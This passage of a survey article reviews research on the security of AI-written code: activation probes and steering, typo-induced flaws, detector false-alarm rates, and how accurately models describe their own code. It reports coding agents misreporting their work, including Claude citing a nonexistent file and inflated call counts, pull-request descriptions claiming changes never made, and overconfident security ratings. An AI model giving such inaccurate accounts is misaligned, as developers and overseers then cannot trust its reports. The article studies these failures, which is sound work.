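where vⱼ is the correction for that weakness and t is the number of tokens written so far. The strength α(t) shrinks exponentially as t grows, because repeated corrections can add up until the text stops making sense. If several probes detect a risk, the system adds all of their corrections. If none does, it leaves the model alone.

The group tried four ways of computing vⱼ. One was the difference of means, which the Fraunhofer team also used. Another used a small neural network trained to predict the correction from the current activations. In the abstract, the group reports gains of 8.9 points in security and 2.1 in functional correctness, but these come from different versions. The neural network raised the share of the 7B model's programs that passed a static analyser from 76.8% to 85.7%. A correction based on the probe's weights gave the best functional score, raising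 the model's HumanEval result from 79.9% to 82.0%. Difference of means did nearly as well on both, with 84.0% on the static analyser and 81.4% on HumanEval.

The other two sizes improved much less. No correction raised the security score of the 3B or 14B model by more than about 1.2 points. Corrections from the code-specialised 14B model lowered the security score of a general-purpose model of the same size from 63.6% to 58.2%.

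Yu's method is more selective than the Fraunhofer one, which adds the same vector everywhere. Making the corrections depend on the probes seems to help. The 7B model scored 84.3% on security and 82.0% on HumanEval with this condition, compared with 81.7% and 77.0% with corrections at every token. The probes evidently detected something useful while the model was still writing.

The Fraunhofer team's evaluation is better, though, because it tests the same programs for both security and function, while Yu and colleagues tested security on one set of tasks and function on another. Their 7B model could therefore have become safer on the security tasks by writing code that didn't work.

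### What would "aware" mean?

Both teams extracted information about security from a model's activations. Wendlinger and colleagues go further and say that models are often "aware" of their flaws, but they don't report how often a flawed token aligns with the insecure direction. Their only token-level evidence is the pair of password functions. MD5 is also an easy case because the code names the outdated method, whereas the missing login check on R1's Uyghur website would leave no token to colour.

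The direction also comes from an easier task than writing code. The Fraunhofer prompts include a secure and an insecure version of the code side by side, whereas a model writing a function has only its own unfinished version.

In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026), Melo, Catarino and colleagues, including one of Yu's co-authors, studied eight models on C code. They computed a difference-of-means direction and compared real vulnerable functions with their repaired versions along it. The vulnerable version lay further toward the insecure end in about 83% to 88% of pairs, depending on the model.

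Judging one function alone was much harder. The AUROC was about 0.65, meaning that a probe would give a randomly chosen vulnerable program a higher risk score than a randomly chosen secure one about 65% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. A repair shifts the activations in a fairly consistent direction, but the shift is small compared with the differences between unrelated programs. Melo and colleagues add that their direction may partly represent code changes in general, since every pair consists of code before and after an edit.

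Newer and larger models have not removed this difficulty. *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) trained probes on three recent open-weight models and gave them extra information about each function, such as where the program calls it. On real C and C++ functions, half of them vulnerable, the best probe was right 60.0% of the time. This was still 7 to 9 points better than asking the same models whether each function was vulnerable.

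The examples also cover only flaws that someone has already found and labelled. Yu and colleagues say their method can't address unknown ones. Melo's directions did carry over to families of flaws they had not been built from, ranking an average of 84% of pairs correctly. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, got lower figures on real Python vulnerabilities of types absent from the training data. Probes on five models ranked the vulnerable function above its repair in 61% to 67% of cases, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

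### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

Even a perfect probe would not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the Fraunhofer study. They examined its attention heads, small components that bring information from earlier text to the current token. The model has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers.

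For each of five types of flaw, Yan and Yao trained a probe on every head and ranked the heads by the probes' accuracy. They then switched off the 256 highest-ranked heads, one at a time, and measured how this changed the model's preference for secure code. If L is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to a program, the effect of a head is

Δ = [L(safe) − L(vulnerable)] with the head off − [L(safe) − L(vulnerable)] with the head on.

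A negative Δ means that the head had been favouring the safe program. The heads with the most readable information were not the ones that drove the choice. A head's rank had almost no correlation with its effect (−0.07 to 0.02 across the five flaws), and the head with the largest effect was never among the 60 that the probes ranked highest.

The correlations alone are inconclusive because some heads favour safe code and others vulnerable code, so their effects could cancel out. But steering gave a similar result. For cross-site scripting, 54.9% of the unsteered outputs were vulnerable. Steering the heads with the best probes reduced this only to 52.9%, while steering the most influential heads reduced it to 17.6%, each at its best setting. For code that loads untrusted data unsafely, steering either set of heads worked about equally well.

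Steering the influential heads often damaged the code in other ways, so Yan and Yao added a second direction for functional correctness, at different heads. On the data-loading tasks, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.7% to zero, and the share of correct programs rose from 58.8% to 94.1%. This is the strongest result in any of these studies, but it calls for some caution. They chose the settings on the same 51 questions they used for the final score, and the method gave no reliable benefit for one of the five flaws, in which a program lets users reach files outside the intended folder.

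### Does steering prove the point?

The best defence of the Fraunhofer claim is that the researchers steered the model along the direction as well as reading it, and the code became safer.

A control experiment strengthens this defence. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 with five random vectors of the same length as v. The share of working and secure programs was 49.0%, about the same as with no steering, compared with 52.9% when they used v. The improvement therefore depends on the direction of v, not just on disturbing the model.

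Subtracting v should make the code less secure, but the evidence is mixed. The share of programs that were both working and secure fell in four of the six models and rose by about a percentage point in Llama 3.1 and Code Llama. Subtracting v more strongly did lower Llama 3.1's share.

Lu's team independently tested the Fraunhofer procedure by applying it to their own cryptographic examples and using the results to steer five models. The share of programs that used the secure option rose from 62.1% to 75.5% in Llama 3.1, but only from 61.9% to 62.2% in DeepSeek-Coder. This is roughly the reverse of the Fraunhofer result, where DeepSeek-Coder gained most and Llama much less. Lu's team used the same layer and strength for every method they tested, and those settings may not have suited the Fraunhofer procedure. Even so, a good result for one model and set of flaws is evidently a poor predictor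 of results for others.

Their own direction worked more consistently. They gave every repair equal weight before combining the pairs, because some shifted the activations 14 to 23 times as far as others and would have dominated the average. Applying the direction raised the share of secure choices by 5.3 to 15.0 points, and reversing it lowered the share in all five models. The share still rose by 3.9 to 13.2 points when they left out all examples of the mistake they were testing. This is good causal evidence that different repairs share something that affects what a model writes. However, the researchers checked only that the programs had a valid structure, not that they passed functional tests.

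Steering therefore shows that the direction can influence the code. It doesn't show that an unsteered model was using the direction, or that it had detected the particular flaw it was writing. Adding v is a bit like requesting secure code in a comment. Such a request often changes the code, but the change doesn't show that the model had already detected the flaw. To support that conclusion, researchers would have to remove information the model already had and see whether its code got worse. Yan and Yao's experiment with the attention heads comes closer to this than steering does.

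The direction may not be specific to code either. When the Fraunhofer team asked Llama 3.1 for advice on planning an event and steered it strongly toward code security, the model put more emphasis on a safe venue and compliance with local rules. This is a single example, and the effect was weaker at normal strength, but v may partly represent caution in general. If so, steering along v could make the model write safer code even when it has not detected any particular flaw.

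All these steering results come from models with 3 to 16 billion parameters, far smaller than current flagships. Wendlinger and colleagues are confident that their results will carry over to larger models, but they didn't test any. It is also unclear how early the information appears. Sternfeld and colleagues looked for it at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

Steering had no effect on some flaws. CodeGuard+ includes tasks on log injection, the line-break mistake that also persisted through three generations of flagship models. Llama 3.1, steered toward security, wrote ten programs for each of these tasks. On average, 9.67 of the ten worked, but none was secure.

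## Predicting a flaw before the code is written

If a model's activations showed that it was about to write flawed code, a coding assistant could ask for a safer version before anyone reviewed the first one. In May 2026, Sternfeld and colleagues tested this possibility by adding small typing errors to requests for code, recording three models' activations at the end of each request, and checking whether the activations predicted which programs would fail their tests.

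The typing errors made the comparison fair because each probe had to distinguish between slightly different versions of the same request. A probe trained on requests for many different programs might learn only that some tasks are harder than others.

### Eighteen typing errors for every token

The models were CodeLlama 70B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen3-Coder 30B, all open-weight and specialised in code. The requests came from CWEval, which tests whether each program works and whether it is secure. For every token in a request, the researchers made 18 altered versions. Six versions had one character replaced with a random letter, six had three characters replaced, and six had the whole token swapped for a similar one. Requests averaged 100 to 146 tokens, depending on the model and language, so a typical request had roughly 1,800 to 2,600 altered versions.

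The models always chose the most likely next token, which made their answers repeatable. When the researchers sent each original request three times, the test results differed in only 2 of 324 cases. So if an altered request gave a different result, the typing error was almost certainly the cause.

Errors in a request often changed whether the code worked or was secure, and they did more harm than good. Errors in the middle, where the task description usually is, did the most damage. In most positions, only a few of the 18 changes had any effect. Qwen3-Coder, which also wrote the most secure code, was the least affected.

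The researchers got similar results when they made the models' choices more random and compared ten programs per request. They also tried two other models, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen2.5-Coder 3B. The larger, gpt-oss 120B, tended to be more sensitive to typing errors, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model against them.

Errors in the request sometimes led to safer code. One task asked for a web address that included a user's ID, and Qwen3-Coder normally wrote code that didn't check the ID. When the researchers garbled the words "user ID" or the example value, it often added the check. They suggest the model relies more on its general training when an important part of the request is unclear.

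### One wrong character and a missing path check

The study's main example is a Python function that unpacks an archive into a chosen folder. A malicious archive can contain file names with paths that lead outside that folder. If the function doesn't check for such paths, unpacking the archive could overwrite files elsewhere on the computer.

Although the request did not mention this danger, DeepSeek-Coder's function worked out where each file would go and refused to unpack the archive if any file would land outside the folder. The researchers then replaced the comma after "otherwise" with a capital V. The new function added a check that the archive and the folder existed, but it no longer checked where the files would go.

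The mistake was in the sentence about returning False if something went wrong. Any reader would still have understood the sentence, and a developer who tested the function with an ordinary archive would have noticed nothing wrong. The researchers chose their changes at random, without using the security tests or the model's internals, so the result is evidence of fragility to ordinary typing errors, not to a deliberate attack.

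It is also an unusually clear case of cause and effect. CrowdStrike could only compare averages over many programs, but here two requests differ by one character, and only one of the resulting programs has the flaw. Even so, the cause explains very little, because a stray V is no reason to leave out a path check. A developer who learned about the V would still not know why the model was so close to leaving the check out.

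The original function passed the security test but wasn't completely safe either. It compared the two paths as text, so a file bound for a neighbouring folder called `output2` would pass a check meant for `output`.

### What the probes predicted

To test whether the activations predicted such changes, Sternfeld and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of model, programming language and type of flaw. Each probe used the model's activations from a single layer, at the last token of the request, to predict whether the resulting program would both work and be secure. The researchers left out combinations in which fewer than 10% of the typing errors changed the result, because these gave the probe too few examples of one outcome.

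They chose the probes' settings and trained the probes on 80% of the altered requests, then tested them once on the other 20%. A simple linear probe worked best for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, and a small neural network worked best for Qwen3-Coder. The choice of layer made little difference.

The researchers report the results as AUC (the AUROC of the previous section), the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen flawed case higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Suppose a probe gives three flawed programs risk scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two sound ones scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The flawed program has the higher score in five of the six possible flawed-sound pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking would give 1.

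The average was about 0.70 for each model, but scores varied a lot between types of flaw. The researchers sorted 18 of these types into two groups. In the first, the program fails to check or clean up input before using it. In the second, the program contains one insecure local choice, such as a weak encryption method or an unsafe setting. The table shows five types from each group.

| Missing input handling | AUC | Insecure local choice | AUC |
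|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 0.857 | Misuse of AES encryption | 0.761 |
| Command injection | 0.830 | File permissions | 0.728 |
| SQL injection | 0.780 | Temporary files | 0.690 |
| Archive path check | 0.749 | Weak RSA encryption | 0.684 |
| XPath injection | 0.640 | Weak DSA signatures | 0.584 |
| **Mean of all nine** | **0.753** | **Mean of all nine** | **0.674** |

The researchers think that models make the two kinds of decision at different times. Handling input safely usually adds a statement or a branch to a function, so the model may have to plan for it before it starts writing. An insecure local choice often differs from the secure one by a single word or number, so the model may not make it until it reaches that point in the code.

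Two exceptions fit this explanation. AES has the highest AUC in the second group, and using it safely takes several statements. XPath injection, in which hostile input alters a search of an XML document, has the lowest AUC in the first group, and its repair changes only the text of the query.

This idea is plausible, and it would mean that missing checks, which leave no line to highlight in the finished code, are easier to predict beforehand than flaws a reviewer can point to. But the researchers sorted the flaws by hand, apparently after seeing which ones scored well, so the difference needs checking on new data. They suggest repeating the experiment with probes that run while the model is writing. If the idea is right, those probes should do better on local choices but not much better on missing checks.

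### Limits of the held-out test

The held-out requests were versions of the same request that the probe was trained on, and the training data usually included other versions with an error in the same token. A probe could therefore do well by learning which words of that one request matter most. The test does not show that a probe trained on some tasks could predict flaws in others, as a coding assistant would need it to do.

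The probes also didn't predict security alone, because a program counted as a failure if it was insecure or didn't work. When the researchers trained probes to predict only whether the code would work, the averages were much the same, at 0.731 and 0.675. Some of the signal may therefore come from typing errors that break the code.

The security results leave out log injection and header injection, the two line-break flaws that persisted through several generations of models, because too few typing errors in the request changed whether the code had either flaw. When a model nearly always makes the same mistake, small changes to the request produce almost no variation for this kind of probe to predict.

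Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested probes on new tasks. He gave 444 programming problems to Qwen3-4B and recorded its activations before it wrote anything. A linear probe on these activations predicted, with an AUC of 0.881, whether the model's first attempt would work. Longer problems tend to be harder, and length alone predicted success with an AUC of 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the probe still had an AUC of 0.842.

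This score is much higher than Sternfeld's, but the probe may have been detecting how difficult each problem was. The set included easy, medium and hard problems, and Di Cicco corrected only for length. The study also covers one small model and doesn't measure security.

### How many warnings would be false?

A developer can't work out from an AUC how many of a detector's warnings will be false. That depends on the risk score at which the detector gives a warning and on how common flaws are.

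As an illustration, imagine a detector that catches 70% of flawed functions and wrongly flags 33% of sound ones. (An AUC of about 0.75 would allow this if the scores for flawed and sound functions followed two bell curves of the same width.) This is what would happen if it checked 1,000 functions:

| Flawed functions | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
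| 500 | 350 | 165 | 68% |
| 300 | 210 | 231 | 48% |
| 50 | 35 | 314 | 10% |
| 10 | 7 | 327 | 2% |

The detector is equally good in every row. If π is the share of functions that are flawed, t the share of flawed ones it catches and f the share of sound ones it wrongly flags, then the share of warnings that are correct is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

When flaws are rare, even a modest f produces more false warnings than correct ones, because sound functions far outnumber flawed ones. The flawed share in the second row is close to what Al Mamun and Uddin measured, but their tasks were meant to test security. The share is probably lower in everyday code, which includes many functions that handle nothing sensitive.

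A stricter threshold would reduce false warnings but miss more flaws. If the same imaginary detector flagged only 5% of sound functions, it would catch about a quarter of the flawed ones. In a set of 1,000 functions with 50 flawed, it would give 12 or 13 correct warnings and 47 or 48 false ones.

Real probes have a similar problem. Lbath and Amini's best probe for checking finished functions caught 60% of the vulnerable ones but also flagged 40% of the sound ones. If 5% of functions were vulnerable, only about 7% of its warnings would be correct.

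In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for faulty lines by tracing how features inside the small model Gemma 2 2B influenced one another as it wrote code. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.80 on Python, but to catch 95% of the faulty lines it also had to flag 78% of the correct ones.

A poor detector can still be useful if its warnings are easy to check. Lbath and Amini's probe takes about a second per function and costs around a dollar per thousand functions, and they plan to have it pass only the riskiest ones to a slower AI reviewer. A warning before the code is written could take even less effort to act on, since the assistant could just try again. But retrying a third of all sound functions would also give it new chances to make mistakes.

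### An error alarm that flagged nearly everything

A score can mislead even when flaws are common. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (October 2025) reported that one feature inside a model reliably predicted incorrect code, while the best feature for predicting correct code did poorly. They measured functional correctness, not security, so a program with a vulnerability counted as correct if it passed its functional tests.

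The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B about 1,000 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, each with three test cases, and counted a program as correct if it passed all three. They recorded the model's activations at the end of each request and used existing sparse autoencoders to split them into features. They discarded features that were often active on ordinary text, then searched all 26 layers for the feature whose strength differed most clearly between correct and incorrect programs. They used half of the problems to choose features, a tenth to set thresholds and the rest for analysis.

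Tahimic and Cheng judged the features by F1. If P is the precision (the share of warnings that are correct) and R is the recall (the share of errors caught), then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both fairly high. The error feature had a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985, for an F1 of 0.821. The other feature, which predicts that code is correct, had a precision of 0.362 and a recall of 0.828, for an F1 of 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents errors as detectable anomalies but has no comparable representation of correct code, and they recommend using the error feature as an alarm for developers.

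This conclusion doesn't account for how often the model was wrong. It solved 29.9% of the problems, so about 70% of its programs contained an error. Flagging every program would give a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1. In general, if a share p of cases are positive, flagging every case gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). The last column of the table applies this formula to the pass rates in the study.

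| Feature | F1 | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, original model | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Errors, after instruction training | 0.772 | 0.762 |
| Correct code, original model | 0.504 | 0.460 |

The error feature did no better than flagging every program as faulty. Judging by its precision and recall, it flagged nearly all of the correct programs too. The feature for correct code had a much lower F1 but beat its own baseline by more. Both had an AUC of only about 0.6, so neither separated good code from bad very well, and the difference in F1 comes mostly from errors being more common than correct programs.

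The same mistake could explain another of the study's findings. The error feature's F1 rose from 0.821 to 0.986 as Tahimic and Cheng made the model's choices more random, and they took this rise as a sign of robustness. But a model that chooses more randomly probably writes more broken programs, so even a detector that flags every program would be right more often.

Other results in this field have the same problem. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) asked seven models whether functions were vulnerable, using six datasets that pair vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. A model's F1 depended mostly on how often it called both versions vulnerable. GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint highest F1 on five of the datasets, but it judged both versions correctly in only 8% to 12% of the pairs in those five.

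*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (Melo, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, reported an F1 of up to 0.89. Half of its samples were buggy, so flagging every sample would score about 0.67, and 0.89 looks like a real improvement. However, that result came from a dataset with only 90 bugs, a fifth of which were used for testing. On another of the study's three datasets, the best F1 was 0.67.

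### What happened when the features changed

Tahimic and Cheng also tested whether features of this kind influence the code. They steered the model with a different feature, which was active on correct programs much more often than on incorrect ones. Strengthening it fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At the model's usual pass rate, that would be about 28 fixed and 44 broken out of 1,000 programs.

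They suggest avoiding this damage by steering only when the error feature predicts a mistake. But that feature flagged nearly everything, so this would still mean steering almost every time.

In a second test, they edited the model's weights so that it could no longer write anything along the steering feature's direction d. Each table of weights W that adds to the activations became

W − W dᵀd.

Removing the feature broke 83.6% of the programs that had been correct, compared with 19.0% when an unrelated feature was removed. The effect is large and clearly causal. But the edited model often produced only comments or nothing at all, which suggests that the feature is necessary for writing code in general and may have little to do with whether the code is right. Removing a feature that really represented correctness should leave the model still writing code, but with more mistakes.

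Steering a model toward correct code has worked better with a whole activation direction than with a single feature. *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* reports that adding such a direction raised the pass rates of two Qwen2.5-Coder models by up to 15.6% and 11.0%, and subtracting it lowered them by similar amounts.

It isn't clear how best to find the direction. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) compared many methods in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the best combination of settings differed between benchmarks. They also tried building the direction from pairs of programs that differed only in the bug, so that it couldn't pick up differences in style, but this didn't help.

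### Larger models and unfamiliar flaws

Each of Sternfeld's probes covered one known type of flaw, and Tahimic and Cheng used a model with only about 2 billion parameters. Later studies have tested larger models and flaws that the probe was not trained on, but they examined finished code, which is easier than predicting a flaw from the request.

Wiryadi used models with up to 33 billion parameters. The probes had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.85 on types of flaw that were in the training data, but did only modestly better than chance on new types. Wiryadi has not yet found a threshold at which the probes could judge a function of a new type alone. In early trials, the probes did no better than chance on some flaws that mostly affect C and C++.

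Lbath and Amini found that their probes were only 1.3 to 2.7 points less accurate on projects that were not in the training data. For their largest model, GLM-5.3-Flash, accuracy dropped more between development and the final test, by about 6 points, probably because the test functions were newer.

Activations seem to contain more information about the kind of code than about whether it is safe. Melo and colleagues' probes distinguished between types of vulnerable C code with an average AUC above 0.9, far better than their probes distinguished vulnerable code from secure code. A probe might therefore detect that a function does something that often leads to a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory) without detecting whether that function contains one.

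Even a probe that ranks pairs well may be relying on something simpler than security. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested probes on 67 models, and the probes picked out the vulnerable version in 76% to 83% of pairs. But repairs usually add code, and always choosing the shorter version would have done better than any probe. Length isn't the whole explanation, because the probes were still right about 78% of the time when the two versions were nearly the same length. When the repair had removed code, they were right only about 55% of the time. Such a probe would probably be little help with the backup encryption key in Cloudflare's library, where the flaw was something Claude had added.

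## What an AI says about its own code

Reading a model's activations requires access to its weights, but anyone can ask a model about the code it has written. Developers who work with coding agents constantly ask whether the tests pass, how a function works or why something broke, and they often act on the answer without checking it.

In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) measured how often such answers were right for Extractor, a working tool that recovers the format of the messages Apple's software sends and stores. Anthropic's Claude wrote all of it over several weeks: 21,000 lines of Python, nearly 22,000 lines of tests and all 210 commits. The developer gave 678 instructions but wrote no code. In September 2026, Leith published the commits along with transcripts of the sessions, which record Claude's answers and the commands it ran. A commit history leaves most of this out, even if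 it includes prompts, as Cloudflare's does.

### Checking the answers claim by claim

One answer can contain many claims, so Leith had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol split the 678 answers into 9,967 parts. Leith kept the 6,818 that a busy reader is most likely to look at, such as concluding paragraphs, bold text and summary tables. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 then sorted these into four kinds of claim, leaving out opinions and statements of intent.

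Each kind of claim needed a different check. A script collected evidence by running code, searching files and tracing the project's history, and Claude Sonnet 5 looked for more until it found nothing new. The two models then separately judged about 3,900 of the claims.

| Kind of claim | How to check it | Right, according to Claude | Right, according to GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported fact | Run or search the code as it stood then | 94.3% | 94.4% |
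| Explanation of an existing mechanism | Read the code as it stood then | 91.1% | 89.5% |
| Diagnosis of a cause | See whether a fix aimed at that cause worked | 89.3% | 90.5% |
| Proposed fix | See whether the project adopted and kept it | 79.4% | 79.8% |

Claude judged answers written by Claude, but it was no more lenient overall than its competitor. A person checked 400 of the verdicts and agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the kind of claim.

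The accuracy figure for proposed fixes counts a proposal as inaccurate if the developer decided not to use it. When Leith left out those 107 cases, accuracy as judged by Claude rose from 79.4% to 93.4%, about the same as for reported facts.

Some of the wrong claims were plausible. When the developer couldn't find a file that Claude had mentioned, Claude said the file was in its own sandbox, out of the developer's reach. It then ran the same command and got the same error. The file had never existed, because every attempt to create it had silently failed. In another answer, Claude wrote that the program called four functions "millions of times", though it had counted the calls half a minute earlier and the highest count was 296,681.

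When 6% to 11% of claims are wrong, a much larger share of answers contain at least one error. If each claim is right with probability a and errors are independent, all n claims in an answer are right with probability aⁿ. About 93.4% of the claims of the first three kinds were right, so an answer with four of them would contain an error with probability 1 − 0.934⁴, or 24%. The measured share of answers with an error was 23.0% according to Claude and 21.6% according to GPT-5.6 Sol. Including proposed fixes raises it to 29.5%. Most of the faulty answers contained a single error. The true share may be higher, since nobody checked the remaining claims.

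### Mistakes that never reached a commit

A commit history doesn't show mistakes that Claude fixed before the code was committed. To find them, Leith built a tool that searches the transcripts for a failed test followed by an edit and then a passing run of an overlapping test. Claude sometimes broke its own code on purpose to see whether a test would fail, which leaves the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore read each episode to separate deliberate breakages from real mistakes, and a person checked every episode that it called a mistake.

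Claude made real mistakes in 15 of 105 code-generation events, or 14.3%. Only four were errors in the program itself. Eight were errors in new tests, and in the other three Claude changed something correctly but forgot to update a test or script that depended on it. The sample is small, so the underlying rate could plausibly be from 9% to 22%. The sample would have been larger if a default setting had not deleted some transcripts after 30 days.

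The other 90 events count as clean because the tests passed, and Claude wrote those tests too. If it had left out a permission check and never tested for one, the event would still count as clean.

A second tool traces the finished code back to its origin. It divides each function into blocks, starting a new one wherever the program can branch, and uses the version-control program Git to look up each block's history. When someone moves part of a large file into a new one, Git can't follow the moved code's history, so the tool searches the old file for the block's text or the name of the surrounding function. If several places match, it marks the origin as unresolved.

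An investigator with the transcripts can trace a block of code back to the instruction, discovery or correction that produced it. About 90% of Extractor's 1,848 blocks came from planned work, and the rest were responses to bugs or failed tests. Tracing would help with a flaw like the backup encryption key in Cloudflare's library, but less with the missing address check, which left no block to trace.

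### One project and 23,000 pull requests

Extractor is one project with one developer, and Claude wrote all the answers. Much of the work involved examining undocumented compiled code, which is unusual. The error rates cover claims of every sort, not just those about security. Applying the 94.3% to a statement such as "this login page is secure" would be a mistake, because most of the facts that Leith checked were simple, such as the number of tests that passed, whereas a page is secure only if no attack works.

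A larger study, *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026), used a much cruder check. It examined 23,247 pull requests written by five coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change submitted for review with a description. The researchers scored each description on whether its length suited the amount of code changed, whether the types of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task.

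Only 1.7% of the descriptions were badly inconsistent with the code by this measure, with rates ranging from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers read 432 inconsistent descriptions by hand. The most common problem, found in 45.4% of them, was a claim about a change the agent had never made. The automatic score detected only 55% of the clear mismatches in a labelled sample, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher than 1.7%.

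*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more reassuring. It used language models to compare the meaning of descriptions and code changes, and the average similarity was 0.94 for AI agents and 0.93 for people. However, a description that mentions a permission check would probably score as very similar to code that handles permissions, even if the code lacks that check. Neither study tested individual claims as Leith did, which probably explains much of the difference between 1.7% of descriptions and more than 20% of answers.

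### Stated confidence and actual security

Developers may also ask a model how likely its code is to be secure. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 programs an 80% chance of being secure, about 80 of them should be secure.

In June 2026, Siddiq and colleagues published a study of security calibration in GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. Each model wrote 12,000 programs for 100 Python tasks designed to invite particular weaknesses. The researchers then asked each model to rate its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the code was secure.

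Their main measure, expected calibration error, groups programs by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence c with the share s that was really secure:

ECE = Σ (n/N) |s − c|,

where n is the number of programs in the group and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 programs a confidence of 0.9 and half are secure, then gives 40 programs a confidence of 0.3 and 30% are secure. The error is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.24. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

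The researchers also measured "False Trust", the share of all programs that were insecure even though the model's confidence was at least 0.8. The last column of the table is a lower bound, calculated from the other figures by assuming that the model was highly confident in every secure program.

| Model | Secure programs | Calibration error | False Trust | Insecure share of high-confidence programs |
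|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 0.463 | 33.9% | at least 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 0.254 | 17.5% | at least 51% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6% | 0.414 | 38.3% | at least 86% |

All three models were overconfident. A developer who accepted only high-confidence programs would have got mostly insecure ones. The models also did poorly on the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's confidence that a program is secure and the outcome (1 for secure, 0 for insecure). Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25. Gemini scored 0.258, Qwen 0.368 and GPT-4o-mini 0.377.

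These results partly reflect how the researchers defined "secure". They told the models to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but counted every program that failed those tests as insecure. Only about 36% of GPT-4o-mini's programs passed the tests, and about 39% of those were secure. Its average confidence was around 60%, so it was overconfident about the question it had been asked, but much less than it appears in the table. Among working programs alone, the calibration errors fell to 0.294 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.153 for Gemini and 0.286 for Qwen.

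Asking a model to list possible weaknesses before giving a number reduced the error to about 0.07 in the best case. But good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful warning. If 12% of programs are secure, a model that answers 12% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell the secure programs from the rest.

In a second test, the models had to repair known vulnerabilities in real projects. Calibration errors were about 0.7, and False Trust ranged from 70% to 83%. Many of the repairs prevented the project from building, and these counted as insecure. Among GPT-4o-mini's repairs that did build, the calibration error was about 0.5, not much worse than on the simple tasks.

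A model that estimates probabilities badly may still recognise flaws. In *Broken by Default* (2026), five models reviewed their own code and detected 70 of 89 flaws, or 79%. That figure doesn't include false alarms. These models are old, as are GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so newer ones may judge their own code better.

### A true description may not be the reason

Leith's checks and the calibration study both compare a model's statements with the software itself, so they measure accuracy, not faithfulness. DeepSeek-R1's praise for payment code that didn't run was inaccurate, but even an accurate description can give the wrong reason for the code.

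Suppose a model's summary of its code includes the sentence "I used placeholders to prevent SQL injection." A reviewer can confirm that the code uses placeholders and that they prevent SQL injection. But the reviewer can't tell from the code whether that is why the model used them. The model might have written the same code only because most similar code in its training data uses placeholders.

The experiment with typing errors shows how a model's explanation of its code can miss the cause of a flaw. When one comma in the request was changed to a V, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a function that no longer checked where unpacked files would go. If asked why the check was missing, the model might have answered that the request didn't mention hostile archives. That would be true, but the request that led to the safe version didn't mention them either, so an explanation has to include the V to account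 for the difference.

A model's recommendations are also a poor guide to what it does. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, asked eight models to rank the best libraries or languages for ten kinds of project, and separately had them write the initial code 100 times for each. The rankings only weakly predicted what the models used. These are older models and the study didn't measure security, but it suggests that a model's answer about which of two methods is safer won't reliably predict which one it will choose.

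### Reasoning written before the code

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning might be a better source than a later explanation because it can influence the code.

In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning of six open-weight models on 173 tasks from CWEval and another security benchmark. They left out GPT and Gemini because outsiders see only summaries of those models' reasoning. The six models usually drafted the code while reasoning. Depending on the model and benchmark, 52% to nearly 100% of the lines in the final code had already appeared word for word in the reasoning.

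In one example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to write a function that builds a web address from a trusted domain and a user-supplied prefix. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified # and ? as invalid in a prefix, since either can make the address lead to a different site. But the code it drafted checked only for slashes and empty text. The model reviewed the draft, concluded that the checks were sufficient and delivered it unchanged. A reader who saw only the first part of the reasoning would have expected a safe function.

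In most cases, reasoning that mentioned security accompanied safe code more often than unsafe code, but the link was weak. Among working programs whose reasoning contained words such as "secure" or "vulnerability", between 5% and 61% failed their security tests.

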